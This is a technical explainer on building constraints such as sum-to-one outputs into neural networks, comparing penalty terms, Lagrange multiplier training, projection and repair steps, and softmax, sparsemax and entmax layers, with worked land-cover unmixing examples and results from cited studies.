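# Building known constraints, such as outputs that sum to one, into neural networks by architecture instead of penalty terms

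## What it means to build a constraint into a network

A neural network is a function y = f(x; θ), where θ is a set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of a patch of ground in several colours, and returns another list y. Designers often know something about y before collecting any data. For example, percentages of a whole add up to 100, a chemical reaction neither creates nor destroys mass, and a motor has a maximum force. The construction of an ordinary network does not guarantee that its outputs satisfy such constraints. Building a constraint into a network means choosing f so that every output satisfies it, whatever values the weights take. The more common practice is to leave f unchanged and discourage violations during training.

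A network learns through small corrections to its weights. *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) describes networks as chains of differentiable operations, so one can compute how the result changes when a weight changes slightly. The designer picks a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on a set of training examples with known answers. A common choice is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between outputs and answers. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. It matters for constraints that the loss depends only on the training examples and that training normally ends with a loss that is small but not zero.

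A constraint is a condition that the output must satisfy. An equality constraint fixes the value of some combination of the outputs, such as their sum. An inequality constraint sets an upper or lower limit, such as requiring a share of land to be zero or more. The feasible set is the set of all outputs that satisfy every constraint, and the constraint violation is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy a constraint.

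Some feasible sets are the same for every input, while others change with it. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the limits of an actuator and the weights of an investment portfolio as examples of fixed sets. In *Pinet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) plan the paths of several vehicles whose start and end positions are part of the input, so each query has its own set of permitted paths. Several methods use nontrivial computation to prepare a fixed feasible set once, and they cannot reuse that preparation when the set changes with the input.

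The probability simplex, a feasible set that comes up throughout this report, is the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. With three entries, it is a filled triangle in three-dimensional space with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One equality and three inequalities define this triangle, and together they imply that no entry exceeds one.

### A pixel with three land types

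Suppose a model receives the measured brightness of one satellite pixel and estimates what shares of the ground are forest, cropland and water. Its raw outputs are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. They sum to 1.2, so the constraint violation is 0.2. Each number is a possible share on its own, but together they add up to more land than the pixel contains.

The numbers are invented, but the task is real. In *Aitchison-Loss Training with Geospatial Embeddings Sharpens Compositional Land-Cover Maps*, Kanno and Tsutsumida (2026) trained networks to estimate the shares of eight land-cover classes inside the 10-metre pixels of the Sentinel-2 satellites. They calculated the reference shares from images that people had labelled at a resolution of 0.25 to 0.5 metres, working out how much of each 10-metre square every class covered. These shares automatically sum to one. The networks' outputs do too, because each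 network ends in a softmax, a layer that always returns positive numbers that sum to one.

Specialists call the general problem unmixing. *Hyperspectral Imaging* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as splitting a mixed pixel into the spectra of its materials and the fraction that each one covers. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies* (2026) explains that requiring the fractions to sum to one expresses the assumption that a pixel's whole signal is the sum of the signals from its materials, while requiring them to be non-negative expresses the fact that no material covers a negative area.

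The second of those is hard to dispute, but the sum condition holds only if the list of materials is complete. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) notes that researchers may sometimes expect the fractions to sum to less than one, since an algorithm may not account for every material in a pixel. It leaves open whether to relax the constraint or count the gap as modelling error. If the example pixel also contained a road, forest, cropland and water would cover less than all of it, and a network built to sum to one would have to assign the road's area to something else. Masiliūnas, Tsendbazar and colleagues (2021), in *Global land characterisation using land cover fractions at 100 m resolution*, met a version of this problem in their training data, where human interpreters had marked parts of some pixels as "unknown". Before training any model, they made the labels satisfy the constraint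 by discarding the points where "unknown" was the largest class and, for the others, removing it and scaling up the remaining classes to 100%.

### Where the condition can enter

A designer who wants a network's three output shares to sum to one can put that condition in the loss, in the architecture, or in a repair step after training.

In the loss, the condition becomes a soft constraint, or penalty term: an extra term that grows with the violation. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, write the combined loss as

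L = α · P + (1 − α) · MSE,

where MSE is the mean squared error, P is the mean squared violation and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The example pixel has a violation of 0.2, so it adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average that makes up P. Gradient descent then pushes the sums towards one on the training pixels. For a pixel outside the training set there is no guarantee at all. The violation there may well be tiny, but Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, point to limited training data and to unusual inputs as the cases where one should worry, and *DiffSlack* (2026) adds the choice of penalty weight and the quality of the optimization to the things on which the result depends.

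A condition built into the architecture is a hard constraint, which the network meets for every input and every setting of its weights, up to numerical error. The shares sum to one even before training, when the weights are random, so their sum cannot depend on the training data. Shares for a pixel from a continent missing from that data will also sum to one.

An architecture guarantees only the constraints that its construction enforces. For example, a simple design predicts only the forest and cropland fractions and computes water as one minus their sum. If it predicts 0.7 for forest and 0.4 for cropland, water comes out at −0.1. The three fractions sum to exactly one, but they are outside the feasible set because the design doesn't enforce non-negativity.

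A repair step corrects a trained network's outputs without changing the network. For all the regression methods they compared, Masiliūnas and colleagues set negative shares to 0 and shares above 100% to 100%, then rescaled the shares to total 100%. For the example pixel, this means dividing each share by 1.2, which gives 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12, or roughly 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. Another option is projection, which replaces the output with the nearest point of the feasible set. For this pixel, projection subtracts a third of the excess from each share, which gives about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. Rescaling gives two and a half times as much water as projection, but both results lie on the simplex, so the constraint provides no basis for choosing between them.

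A well-defined repair applied after training enforces the constraint on unseen inputs as reliably as a hard constraint does, because it works on whatever the network returns. But it has no influence on training, so gradient descent tunes the weights for the raw outputs instead of the repaired ones that people will use. If the designer instead makes the same repair the last layer of the network and trains through it, the weights can adapt to it. The repair must then be differentiable, at least almost everywhere, so that the gradient of the loss can pass back through it to the weights.

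Grontas and colleagues measured the benefit of training a network through its constraint layer. Their system, Πnet, outputs good solutions to constrained optimization problems and ends in a projection layer. They trained one network through the projection and another with a penalty in the loss, adding the projection to the second network only at test time. Constraint violation was the same for both because both used the projection at test time. After about eight seconds of training each, the relative suboptimality, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable solution, averaged 0.00216 for the first network and 0.02178 for the second. With 50 seconds of training, the first network's average fell to 0.0007, while extra training and tuning did not improve the second's.

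Their one-dimensional example shows how such a gap arises. The output y must not exceed the input x. Without that constraint the best answer is x + 2, so an unconstrained network learns to return x + 2, and projection then moves it to x. The best permitted answer is x − 2, but a region of worse answers separates it from x + 2, and projection never reaches it. In another of their examples, the objective has no best value without the constraint, and an unconstrained network's outputs diverge to infinity.

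These are optimization problems, in which the objective pushes the output out of the feasible set. Land shares are a milder case because every training label already sums to one, so a decent network will learn to come close. Repairing the output late probably does less harm there, though the same argument applies.

### Conditions on one output and conditions on the whole function

A single output is enough to check whether three shares sum to one, but other constraints concern how the outputs change when the inputs change. For example, water absorbs near-infrared light strongly, so a designer might require that the water share never go up when the near-infrared brightness goes up and all else stays equal. A network violates this constraint if it returns a water share of 0.1 for one pixel and 0.3 for a second pixel that differs only in being brighter in the near-infrared. Each output may be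 valid by itself, with shares that sum to one, so a repair step that handles one output at a time cannot detect the violation.

Grontas and colleagues make this distinction when they compare Πnet with input-convex networks. The architecture of an input-convex network ensures that its single output is a convex function of the input. On a graph, the curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This guarantee concerns the shape of the function, whereas Πnet guarantees that each output vector lies in the feasible set and lets the function take any shape inside it. Symmetries are also conditions on the whole function. For example, testing whether the land shares stay the same when someone rotates the image requires comparing the outputs for at least two images.

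Withholding part of the input is also an easy way to enforce some properties of this kind. A network that receives only a pixel's spectrum must return the same shares for any two pixels with identical spectra, wherever on Earth they are and whatever the network's weights. Masiliūnas and colleagues supplied latitude and longitude so that their models could learn spatial patterns, but they withheld some of the soil data. The makers of the soil maps had used a land-cover map as an input, so the team left out the soil features it had significantly influenced, because predicting land cover from them would have been circular.

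Withholding an input only prevents a model from depending on it directly. A model that isn't given coordinates can still behave differently in the tropics and in Norway if it receives temperature and rainfall, which carry a lot of information about latitude.

### What to ask of each method

Useful questions about every method are whether its output meets the condition exactly, how the method affects accuracy, and whether meeting the condition makes the answer right.

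Constraints built into a network can hold with different degrees of exactness. Beucler and colleagues built conservation laws into a climate-modelling network, which satisfied them to about a billionth of a percent, the computer's rounding error. Πnet computes its projection in repeated steps. After any finite number of steps, the equalities hold, but the inequalities hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the steps continue. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) handle nonlinear constraints with another iterative procedure and prove that it reaches any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions. Researchers call all of these constraints "hard", so readers need to check how exactly each method satisfies them.

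Building in a constraint could raise or lower accuracy. A true constraint excludes only wrong answers, but a badly designed layer may also put some correct functions out of reach or make training harder. Universal approximation guards against the first problem. It means that a family of networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of the permitted kind. Zhao and colleagues prove it for their own constraint layer and list it as unknown for several earlier ones. Such a theorem establishes that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. In the climate experiment, the constrained network's mean squared error came within 3% of the best unconstrained network's, and Beucler and colleagues attribute the small loss of accuracy partly to harder optimization.

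An output can satisfy the constraint and still be far from the truth. Because the true shares sum to one, the violation of an output equals the sum of its errors. If the true shares for the example pixel are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then the raw outputs 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 have errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the violation is 0.2. The outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 have errors of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so their violation is zero, but they describe the pixel far less accurately. Beucler and colleagues derive the same relation for linear constraints in general, so errors of any size can cancel to give zero violation.

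One of the models used by Masiliūnas and colleagues, a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), first predicted whether each of seven land classes was present in a pixel. In extreme cases, it predicted that none were. Seven zeros can't be rescaled to sum to 100%, so the team assigned each class an equal seventh, which meets the constraint but no longer estimates what is in the pixel.

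## What a penalty term enforces and what it leaves open

Suppose three separate instruments estimate the forest, cropland and water shares of the example pixel, and a designer uses their readings of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 as training targets. The readings sum to 1.2, so an output that matches all of them cannot sum to one. With a penalty term, the output that minimizes the loss is a compromise between matching the readings and summing to one.

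Write t₁, t₂, t₃ for the targets, y₁, y₂, y₃ for the outputs and s for the sum of the outputs. The loss is the squared distance to the targets plus a quadratic penalty with weight μ:

L = (y₁ − t₁)² + (y₂ − t₂)² + (y₃ − t₃)² + μ(s − 1)².

At the minimum, the slope of L with respect to each output is zero, so 2(yᵢ − tᵢ) + 2μ(s − 1) = 0, or yᵢ = tᵢ − μ(s − 1). The penalty lowers all three shares by the same amount. Adding the three equations gives s = 1.2 − 3μ(s − 1), and solving for the violation v = s − 1 gives

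v = 0.2 / (1 + 3μ).

With a penalty weight of μ = 1, the shares are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, which sum to 1.05 and so violate the constraint by 0.05. With μ = 100, the violation is about 0.0007. No finite weight brings it to zero, but as μ grows, the shares approach the projection of the targets onto the set of values that sum to one, which is about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03.

A large weight also makes the minimum harder to reach. The second derivative of the loss is 2(1 + 3μ) when all three outputs rise together, which changes the sum, but only 2 when one share rises and another falls by the same amount, which doesn't. The ratio of the two, 1 + 3μ, is the condition number. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for every direction, so the step has to be short enough not to overshoot in the steep direction, and progress in the flat directions is slow. With the best fixed step, cutting the error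 to a hundredth takes about 10 steps at μ = 1 and about 690 at μ = 100.

In this example, the violation multiplied by the condition number is always 0.2, so making the violation ten times smaller makes the condition number ten times larger. Practical optimizers adapt their steps, and a network's weights add more curvature, so the step counts are only illustrative.

### When the constraint comes free

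The remaining violation came from targets that broke the constraint. If every training target sums to one, as land-cover labels usually do, fitting the targets no longer conflicts with meeting the constraint. In one common case, this makes the penalty unnecessary.

In a network whose last layer is linear, each output is a weighted sum of the features h from the layer before, plus a learned constant, the intercept. If this layer is fitted by least squares, without regularization, until the loss cannot fall further, the sum of the three fitted outputs is the least-squares fit to the sum of the three targets, because the least-squares equations are linear in the targets. The targets sum to 1 for every training pixel, so an intercept of 1 with zero weights fits their sum perfectly. As long as the features vary independently over the training set, no other solution fits as well. The three weights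 on each feature therefore sum to zero and the three intercepts sum to one, so the outputs sum to one for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The same argument covers any linear equality that all the targets obey.

For example, suppose a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 on three training pixels, whose forest, cropland and water shares are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The fitted slopes are 0.15 for forest, 0.05 for cropland and −0.2 for water, which sum to zero. At a feature value of 5, far outside the training range, the predictions are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. They still sum to one, but the fit does not keep the shares non-negative.

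Deep networks rarely meet the conditions of this result. Training normally stops before the last layer reaches its optimum, and the sum converges slowest for features that barely vary in the training data. The outputs for a new pixel in which such a feature is large can then visibly violate the constraint. If there are more features than training pixels, even a perfect fit to the training pixels doesn't determine the sum for other pixels.

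Regularization can preserve a sum constraint. Kernel ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, and its predictions are weighted sums of the training targets. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves that these weights sum to one for every input if the penalty excludes the intercept. So if the targets for every training example have the same total, the predictions have that total too. This no longer holds if the intercept is also penalized. With 100 training pixels whose targets each sum to one, features that average to zero and a penalty of 1 on the squared intercepts, the outputs sum to 100/101, or about 0.99.

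With other losses, the predicted shares can fail completely to sum to one. Minimizing squared error leads a model to predict means, while minimizing absolute error leads it to predict medians. Suppose three pixels are pure forest, pure cropland and pure water, and no features tell them apart. The mean of each share is 1/3, so the means sum to one, but the median of each share is 0, so the medians sum to zero.

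### Fixed weighted sums

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties with fixed weights are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They criticize the fixed weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies the constrained quantity itself by a constant c and adds it to the loss. They explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize the violation of the constraint, as μ(s − 1)² does.

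For the pixel, replacing the quadratic penalty with c(s − 1) gives yᵢ = tᵢ − c/2, so the outputs sum to 1.2 − 1.5c. The sum is exactly one when c = 2/15, about 0.133, which the quadratic penalty never achieves. With c = 0.1 the sum is 1.05. With c = 0.2 it is 0.9, because the new term keeps falling after the sum drops below one. The right value of c, called the Lagrange multiplier, depends on the targets. A second pixel whose targets sum to 0.9 would need c = −0.067, so no single constant works for both.

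For some problems no constant works. Ramirez and colleagues minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, under the condition that sin x is at most ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. Cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, x = arcsin ε. The weighted sum cos x + c sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint, either x = 0, where its value is 1, or x = π/2, where its value is c. Any c below 1 therefore puts the minimum at π/2, which violates the condition. Any c above 1 puts it at 0, which satisfies the condition with far more room than necessary but gives the largest possible value of cos x. At c = 1 both endpoints are minima. A quadratic penalty can get close to the true solution. For ε = 0.5, minimizing cos x + 10·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² gives a point where sin x is about 0.53, slightly past the limit.

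Their other examples concern the search for a usable weight. One is a linear classifier for 400 points, half in each class, whose average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. At a weight of 1 the average was 54%, and at the next value, 2.15, it was 75% with an accuracy of only 74%. None of the 20 weights gave an average of 70%, where an accuracy of 84% is possible. They note that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight, so the example illustrates the effort of searching rather than the absence of a suitable weight.

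In another, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits had to keep at most half of its connections. The team halved the search interval repeatedly and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target:

| Run | Weight c | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
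| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Training accuracy was above 99.9% in every run, so overshooting the target did almost no harm on this easy task. A designer who only wanted to stay under 50% could have stopped at run 2. Landing close to the limit took seven runs, which is useful when further pruning would lower accuracy.

Quadratic penalties need tuning too. In *Discretely-constrained deep network for weakly supervised segmentation*, Peng, Kervadec and colleagues (2019) trained networks to outline organs in medical scans, using known limits on organ size. They point out that a squared penalty on the size may need a different weight for each image. They also note that the penalty uses the sum of the pixel probabilities, which is the same when every pixel has a probability of 50% as when half the pixels have 100% and the rest have 0%. The sum can therefore be within the limits even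 if the size is far outside them after each probability is rounded to yes or no.

### Learning the weight during training

Lagrange multiplier training lies between a fixed penalty and a built-in constraint. The weight starts at zero and becomes a quantity that training adjusts. After each step on the network's weights, the multiplier λ changes in proportion to the current violation:

λ ← λ + η(s − 1),

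where η is a step size. A sum above one raises λ, and a sum below one lowers it. For an inequality, λ also has to stay at zero or above. In the pixel example, with η = 0.4 and the best outputs recomputed after each update, the violation goes from 0.2 to 0.08, 0.032 and 0.0128, and λ approaches 2/15. The violation tends to zero at a finite weight, and the condition number stays at 1.

On the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of them met the target. The multiplier settled at 1.83, a value the sweep of fixed weights had missed because it went from 1 straight to 2.15. The method added about 5% to the computing time per run for this task and under 2% for the sparsity task. On the cosine problem, however, the plain updates oscillate or get stuck at an end of the interval. Only a damped version converges to the solution, and damping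 adds another setting to tune.

A more basic limit is that training adjusts the multipliers to the training data. If the average probability is 70% on the 400 training points, it may differ on the next 400. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this and reply, fairly, that penalties generalize no better. They recommend enforcing the constraint directly wherever its structure allows, for example with a constrained output layer.

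The limit is more severe when the condition applies to each output, such as shares that sum to one. Each training pixel needs its own multiplier, as the pixels with sums of 1.2 and 0.9 did, and a new pixel has none. *Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* (2022) gives every input a multiplier vector inside the top layer, chosen so that the outputs satisfy the linear equalities. If the network also computes these multipliers for new inputs, the method enforces a hard constraint.

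### Penalties in physics-informed networks

Most of the evidence of penalties failing comes from physics-informed neural networks. Such a network typically takes a position and a time and returns a physical quantity, such as temperature, at that point. Its loss includes the squared residual of a differential equation, evaluated at a finite set of collocation points. The residual is the amount by which the network's function fails to satisfy the equation. Other terms penalize errors in the starting state and at the boundaries. There are often no other data, so the penalties alone must determine the answer.

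Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested a penalty term on the equation for convection, in which a wave travels at constant speed without changing shape. For speeds above 10 in their units, the relative error was almost 100%. Reducing the penalty's weight made the loss easier to minimize, but the solutions no longer satisfied the equation. Networks of the same architecture did far better when training began with a slow wave and gradually sped it up, so the network could represent the solution and the failure came from how it was trained.

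Part of the difficulty resembles the pixel's steep and flat directions. The penalty μ(s − 1)² is zero for every output that sums to one, so the targets must determine which of them is best. A differential equation likewise usually has many solutions until one adds starting and boundary conditions. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) describes the result as a valley, with the equation's penalty flat along the floor. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (2020) traced failures to stiffness, where some directions need much smaller steps than others.

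Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *FP64 is All You Need* and attribute the failures to rounding. With the usual 32-bit numbers, rounding triggered their optimizer's convergence test too early, and the convection network failed from all 2,000 random starting points they tried. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell only slightly further, but the error in the solution dropped steeply.

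Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that using 64-bit numbers was not enough to prevent failure. Xu and colleagues had used a dense grid of 10,201 collocation points. With 144 points, a 64-bit network failed on the wave equation. Its residual was low at the collocation points and large between them, so the network had met the constraint only where the loss measured it. Adding a term that penalizes steep changes in the residual removed the failure. With 444 points in total, including those on the boundaries, the relative error was 0.0004, compared with 0.008 for the earlier 64-bit method with 10,504 points.

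The two diagnoses are compatible. Andersen and Matsubara themselves found one equation, Allen–Cahn, where the loss at new points fell along with the training loss and higher precision fixed the problem. Both remedies keep the equation as a penalty, so the 2021 failures are poor evidence that soft constraints cannot work on these problems. But a low loss at the collocation points does not guarantee that the equation holds elsewhere, so one has to check the residual at new points.

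A different test used algebraic constraints, which are closer to the land shares. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, trained networks to imitate a simulated distillation column and varied the penalty weight. They ran the test with six constraints, some of them nonlinear, and again with only the four that are linear in the outputs. The validation results were:

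| Penalty weight | Violation, six constraints | Squared error, six constraints | Violation, four linear constraints | Squared error, four linear constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.00000004 | 0.0069 | 0.00019 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.0024 | 0.0090 | 0.00031 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.0039 | 0.00032 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.0059 | 0.00051 |
| 100 | 0.0034 | 0.108 | 0.0064 | 0.0023 |

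With six constraints, as with the pixel whose targets sum to 1.2, a heavier penalty weight reduces the violation but increases the error. Beucler and colleagues also found this trade-off in their climate network. The network without a penalty matched the data almost perfectly and still had a violation of 0.239, which suggests that the simulated data violate some of the constraints. If so, a larger squared error does not prove that a network describes the column less accurately.

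The linear case is stronger evidence against the penalty. There the data satisfy the constraints to within about a billionth, so a perfect fit would bring both the error and the penalty to zero, with no trade-off between them. Yet raising the weight from 1 to 100 increased both the violation and the error, and a weight of 0.1 did worse on both than no penalty. The remaining violation and error must come from the training, which ran for 1,200 passes through the data at every weight. Longer training or a separately tuned step size might have reduced them. Iftakher and colleagues also trained a network with a projection layer for the same number of passes. Its violation was about 0.0000001, and its error was lower than that of the network without a penalty.

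Small constraint violations can matter more when a model's output becomes its next input. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) warns that these violations can compound over long simulations into physically implausible predictions, even if the model satisfies the physics on average during training.

### Where a penalty is the better choice

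Some conditions are preferences, and a designer may want smooth land-cover maps without knowing how much roughness is too much. Any hard limit would then be arbitrary, so Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for such cases. They also acknowledge that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough and works with ordinary training code without changes.

Penalties also suit constraints that may be false. For example, the listed shares shouldn't sum to one if the class list omits a road. If the road covers a fifth of the pixel, they should sum to 0.8, and a quadratic penalty with μ = 0.1 moves the sum only to about 0.85, so the result stays close to the data. If the measurement errors and the unlisted part of the ground both follow bell curves centred on zero, the quadratic loss gives the most probable shares when μ equals the variance of a single measurement divided by the variance of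 the unlisted part. A large μ therefore suits someone who trusts the class list more than the instruments. When the list is incomplete, the remaining gap between the sum and one is an estimate of what the list left out, and forcing the gap to zero would make the shares less accurate.

Other constraints have no practical layer. A differential equation has to hold at every point of a region, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that imposing one exactly is often very difficult. The 70% requirement concerns an average over many people or objects, so a layer that handles one input at a time cannot determine whether the network meets it. Penalties and multipliers can still be applied to such constraints because they need only a quantity whose slope one can compute.

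### Unmatched comparisons

An experiment that compares a hard constraint with a soft one has to keep everything else equal. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) reports results that could easily be misread on this point. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The team trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. The hard version rescaled the network's internal vectors to length one after every stage, while the soft version used a penalty to discourage other lengths.

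All 10 runs with the hard constraint passed 95% accuracy on unseen sums, after an average of 720 passes through the data. None of the 80 runs with a penalty term did, across eight penalty weights from 0.001 to 100. The best weight reached an average accuracy of 43%.

Hampton and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the two versions also differed in how the network turned its internal vectors into answers. Such details matter a lot in their other experiments, where none of 20 runs passed 95% with the hard rescaling but neither normalized output weights nor weight decay (a routine penalty on large weights). They add that other researchers had sped up grokking with a soft constraint that used a different target length and acted elsewhere in the network. They suggest that a fair test would match the hard and soft versions in target length and output stage.

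## Output layers whose values sum to one

A designer who wants shares that sum to one rarely needs a penalty, because a final layer can turn any list of numbers into a point on the probability simplex. The numbers that enter the layer are the logits, and they may be negative or larger than one. Softmax, the most common layer of this kind, takes the exponential of each logit, which is always positive, and divides it by the total:

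pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Suppose a network produces the logits 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 for forest, cropland and water. Their exponentials are 3.320, 2.226 and 1.105, which total 6.651. Dividing each exponential by this total gives shares of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

The speech researcher John Bridle named softmax in two 1989 conference papers, published in 1990. Bridle wanted to interpret a network's outputs as the probabilities of different classes, so they had to be positive and sum to one for every input. The name describes a soft version of picking the maximum, in which the largest logit gets the largest share but the others also get some. Ludwig Boltzmann had used the same formula in 1868 for the probabilities of physical states with different energies.

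Plenty of other formulas would also give positive numbers that sum to one. One reason to prefer exponentials comes from Agrawal, Barratt and Boyd (2020), in *Learning Convex Optimization Models*, who describe softmax as the solution of an optimization problem. Among all points y on the simplex, it maximizes

z₁y₁ + … + zₙyₙ + H(y), where H(y) = −(y₁ log y₁ + … + yₙ log yₙ).

The weighted sum of the logits is largest when the highest logit has a share of one, while the entropy H is largest when all shares are equal. When the weighted sum plus H is at its maximum, its slope with respect to every share equals the same Lagrange multiplier λ, so zᵢ − log yᵢ − 1 = λ, or yᵢ = exp(zᵢ − 1 − λ). The shares sum to one only if λ = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) − 1, which gives softmax.

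With multiplier training, each pixel needed its own multiplier and a new pixel had none. Softmax avoids this problem because a formula gives the multiplier for any logits (0.89 in the example). *Expressing linear equality constraints in feedforward neural networks* generalizes this case to other linear equalities.

Agrawal and colleagues also add upper and lower limits on the shares to the same optimization problem. If forest is limited to at most 0.45, for instance, its share becomes 0.45, and cropland and water split the remaining 0.55 in their old proportion, into 0.37 and 0.18.

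### Slopes, corners and zeros

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels in the division. The logits 11.2, 10.8 and 10.1 therefore give the same shares as 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying the logits does change the shares. Doubling 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, gives shares of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07.

Training needs the slope of each share with respect to each logit. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. For softmax, the slope of pᵢ with respect to its own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and with respect to another logit zⱼ it is −pᵢpⱼ. In matrix form this is diag(p) − ppᵀ. For the example it is:

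| | Forest logit | Cropland logit | Water logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest share | 0.250 | −0.167 | −0.083 |
| Cropland share | −0.167 | 0.223 | −0.056 |
| Water share | −0.083 | −0.056 | 0.139 |

Each column of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because the outputs always total one, so any increase in one output is matched by an equal total decrease in the others. Each row sums to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the outputs unchanged.

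Every entry of the softmax Jacobian contains a product of two factors, and near a corner of the simplex at least one of them is close to zero. At the shares (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), no entry is larger than 0.002. These small values are harmless if the pixel is all forest. If it is all cropland, the output is almost as wrong as it can be, yet the squared error has a slope of at most 0.006 with respect to any logit, so gradient descent barely corrects it.

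The usual remedy is to change the loss to cross-entropy, −(t₁ log p₁ + … + tₙ log pₙ) for targets t. When the targets sum to one, its slope with respect to logit i is pᵢ − tᵢ. The small factors disappear because the logarithm undoes the exponential. In the same situation, the largest slope is 0.999.

Softmax cannot return an exact zero, because the exponential of a finite logit is always positive. In unmixing, where the outputs are the fractions of each material in a pixel, many pixels lack some of the materials, and the network can only approach zero for those by lowering their logits. *SUnAA* (2023) mentions a network that uses a sparse variation of softmax for this reason.

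Penalizing the sum of the absolute values, the standard way to encourage zeros in statistics, does not help when outputs are nonnegative and sum to one, because that sum is always one. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) notes this conflict. In *nnAEU*, Dabier, Kervazo and colleagues (2026) put softmax at the end of their abundance network and penalize the sum of the square roots of the shares instead. The roots sum to 1 for a pure pixel and to 1.73 for three equal shares, so the penalty favours pixels with few materials, though softmax still keeps every share above zero.

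### Other routes to the simplex

The simplest alternative is to make the raw outputs non-negative and divide them by their sum. *AGSA-Net* (2026) makes them non-negative by taking absolute values. Raw outputs of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05. A raw output of zero gives a share of exactly zero, but if all of them are zero the division is undefined, a problem Masiliūnas and colleagues had with their random forest. The slopes of the shares with respect to the raw outputs are also inversely proportional to the total, so they become very large when all the raw outputs are small. Absolute values add another complication because −0.8 and 0.8 give the same share, and a raw output moving from one to the other passes through zero.

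Sparsemax projects the logits onto the simplex. Agrawal and colleagues obtain such a projection by using squared distance in place of the entropy problem. The solution subtracts one threshold τ from every logit and sets negative results to zero. The only difficulty is finding τ, and sorting solves it:

1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k times the k-th logit exceeds the sum of the top k logits.
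3. Set τ to the sum of the top k logits minus one, divided by k.
4. Subtract τ from every logit and replace negative results with zero.

For 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the test compares 2.2 with 1.2, then 2.6 with 2.0, then 1.3 with 2.1. The third comparison fails, so k = 2 and τ = (2.0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The earlier projection, which corrected the raw outputs 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, used the same calculation, but all three shares stayed positive.

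The zero makes training harder. Water's share would not change until its logit rose from 0.1 to above 0.5, so the squared error has no slope with respect to that logit, even if the pixel is 20% water. Cross-entropy is worse, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. One loss that works is half the squared distance from the logits to the targets, minus half the squared distance from the logits to the output. Its slope with respect to each logit is pᵢ − tᵢ, as for softmax with cross-entropy.

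Entmax is a family of layers with a parameter α, ranging from softmax at α = 1 to sparsemax at α = 2. At α = 1.5, each share is the square of (zᵢ/2 − τ), or zero if zᵢ/2 − τ is negative, and τ is again chosen so that the shares sum to one. In the example, τ is about −0.18 and the shares are 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. Water's share reaches exactly zero if its logit falls to −0.4.

| Layer | Forest | Cropland | Water | Exact zeros |
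|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Never |
| Division by the sum | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Only for a raw output of zero |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 | When water's logit is −0.4 or lower |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | When water's logit is 0.5 or lower |

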